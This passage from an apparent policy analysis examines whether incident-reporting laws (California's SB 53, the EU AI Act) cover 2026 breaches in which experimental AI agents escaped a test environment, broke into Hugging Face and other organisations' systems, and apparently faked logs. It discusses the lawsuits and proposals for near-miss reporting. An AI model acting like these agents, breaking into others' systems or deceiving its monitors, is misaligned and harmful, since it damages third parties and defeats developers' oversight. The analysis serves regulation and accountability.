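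It is unclear whether the agents faked their logs to hide from OpenAI or for another reason, such as to make a test result look legitimate. The act refers to techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests that some kind of purpose is required, and a model's purpose is hard to prove. It is also unclear whether the episode demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A developer could say that a raid on an AI website was nowhere near causing mass casualties. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents had escaped together and concealed some of what they did, and that the next target might be a hospital or a power company. The wording supports either view, and Snow's brief public statement doesn't show how the office weighed them.

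Whether Anthropic had to report its three breaches would depend on whether the model had deceived Anthropic, and breaking into somebody else's computers doesn't prove that it had. New York's law was not yet in force, but its definition is very similar and would probably have led to the same result.

Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, so the state may have learned something about the escape that way. An escape on this scale should affect OpenAI's assessment of those risks, but the public can't tell whether its summary mentioned the escape.

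Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to judge under the act because a company that files no incident reports may have had no qualifying incidents, may have missed them, or may have interpreted the clauses narrowly.

### The EU's definition and its research exemption

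The EU's wording better fits a cyberattack that injures nobody. Serious harm to property counts whatever its monetary value, and a breach that exposes personal data might infringe the fundamental right to data protection. The Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches under its five-day deadline. But Article 3(49) of the Act doesn't list them as a separate harm, so a company could argue that it has to report a breach only if it led to one of the Act's four harms.

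The AI Act may not have applied at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models in an internal test. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly.

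The exemption makes sense for work that stays in the laboratory, since a researcher who trains an experimental model and deletes it a week later affects nobody else. That reasoning fails once agents are inside another organisation's computers. But whether the exemption applies depends on the stage of development, not on who gets hurt. Lawyers made this objection in October, saying that the exemption puts testing out of the law's reach, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

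The Commission could dispute the exemption for work before release in at least two ways. First, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc relates that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Second, the exemption would be much harder to claim if a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, or one only slightly different.

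For this reason, careless descriptions of the breach can mislead. Whether the law applies in Europe could depend on whether OpenAI released the model. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces that 15 states are jointly demanding information from the company, says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. California's complaint instead describes agents that should have stayed in OpenAI's research environment.

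### The EU inquiries

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, according to Constantin, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Dublin the same day that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She didn't name the companies. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. To answer that well, a company would need evidence about containment as well as measurements of how well its models hack.

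The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. In at least one reported case, agents took over a German website in May. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to the incident.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". The timing of the Hugging Face breach is another difficulty, because it came a few weeks before the Commission's main enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the duties in Article 55 had applied for almost a year.

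### Calls for a stronger California law

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the compromise that produced it. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach because it had "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Under SB 1047, an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured. Incidents could include a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The breach could plausibly have fitted either description, but the state would still have had to show that it increased the risk of critical harm.

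A spokesperson for Governor Newsom defended the narrower law, saying SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions each year, but "critical safety incident" isn't one of them. The condition that caused the problem could therefore stay as it is unless legislators change it.

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI also called on California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious events, such as breaking into computers or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

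The request addresses a real weakness in California's law. The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so poor monitoring delays the duty to report and may prevent it from ever arising. Requiring monitoring would remove the advantage this gives companies that monitor poorly, but the state would not learn of more incidents unless legislators also changed the definition. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so the first three clauses of the definition would not have applied even with perfect monitoring.

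Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, saw a possible commercial advantage for OpenAI. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and smaller competitors might struggle to pay for them. This is a reason to look carefully at which companies a new rule would cover, but it doesn't show that the rule would be wrong, because an agent that escapes from a small company can do as much damage as one that escapes from a large one.

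### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the breach in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta called the breach "entirely foreseeable".

The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites as legal grounds the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute.

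According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. None of these claims depends on the number of casualties. A general law about honest business practice could therefore apply to conduct that the specialised AI law's reporting rules didn't cover, but only through a lawsuit, which began four months after the breach.

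The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control. It might include an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as the swarm that, according to the complaint, took over part of OpenAI's own systems. The state says it asked for details of every incident and received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

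The financial penalties look small. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, gives the amount sought as $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, for both of the OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the total would be $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by each misleading statement, and reach a much larger sum. For comparison, SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The state is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to restore money that people or organisations lost. The ordered changes could affect testing more than the fine would, since they might specify how the company must contain and monitor its agents.

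OpenAI responded that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that the suit singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The breaches at Anthropic and Meta support that point, but they don't disprove the allegation that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. They are a good argument for a reporting rule that applies to every developer, because a lawsuit against one company reveals little about the others.

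### Should companies have to report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Most of the summer's incidents were near misses by California's standard, though the organisations whose systems the agents entered might disagree.

The main argument for reporting near misses is that they are far more common than disasters and so reveal problems earlier. Suppose that each loss of control has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone. Over 80 independent events, the chance that none of them does is about 92%:

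0.999^80 ≈ 0.92

A regulator that is told only about injuries would then most likely hear nothing, even though the company's containment had failed 80 times. It also couldn't work out how dangerous a typical failure is, because that requires the number of failures as well as the number of injuries. Even 80 failures without an injury would be compatible with an injury rate of up to about 4% per failure, by a standard statistical rule of thumb.

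Near-miss reports would also make officials less dependent on what companies choose to publish. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from OpenAI and from investigators who worked within limits OpenAI set. California's attorney general issued subpoenas and then sued to learn more. A short mandatory report would have been quicker and cheaper for both sides and reached the state in time to warn other possible targets.

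The most obvious objection is the volume of reports. If the nonprofits are right that companies are examining thousands of events, a rule that covered all of them could make the important ones hard to find. The staff time would be manageable, since 3,000 reports a year at four hours each would require about seven full-time employees. Sorting the reports would be harder, because a forbidden web search and the first sign of a coordinated escape might look much alike in a brief summary.

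A vague definition would make this worse. Software agents fail often, and most failures have nothing to do with safety. A company that feared a fine might report every failure while a less cautious rival reported only a few, so the figures would reflect how cautious each company was rather than how safe its models were. Careful companies could also look worse because they monitor their agents more closely and so find more incidents.

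Confidentiality is the other main difficulty. A detailed report might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, or reveal how a developer monitors its models. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, it must also publish a yearly report that combines incidents and removes names. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may still guess which company was involved in an unusual incident.

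On the office's own interpretation of the law, that first yearly report need not mention Hugging Face, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

Companies may also fear that their reports will become evidence against them. OpenAI gave the attorney general's office a figure for its losses of control, and the figure appeared in a public complaint. One solution comes from US aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that they report promptly. The arrangement doesn't protect people who commit crimes or cause accidents. An AI version could protect prompt and honest reports of accidental escapes, while leaving companies liable for damage to others and for concealing what happened.

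Reporting rules could reasonably depend on how far an event spreads. If an agent enters someone else's computer system without permission, the developer could be required to report it within a few days, whether or not anyone was injured. Such an event is easy to define, and the victim has an obvious interest in being warned. If an agent breaks a rule but stays inside the developer's own systems, a count of such events by type every three months would probably be enough. Large developers in California already send the state summaries on about that schedule. Deception aimed at a company's own monitors should also be reported within a few days, even if it stays inside the company's systems, because it makes the company's other reports less reliable.
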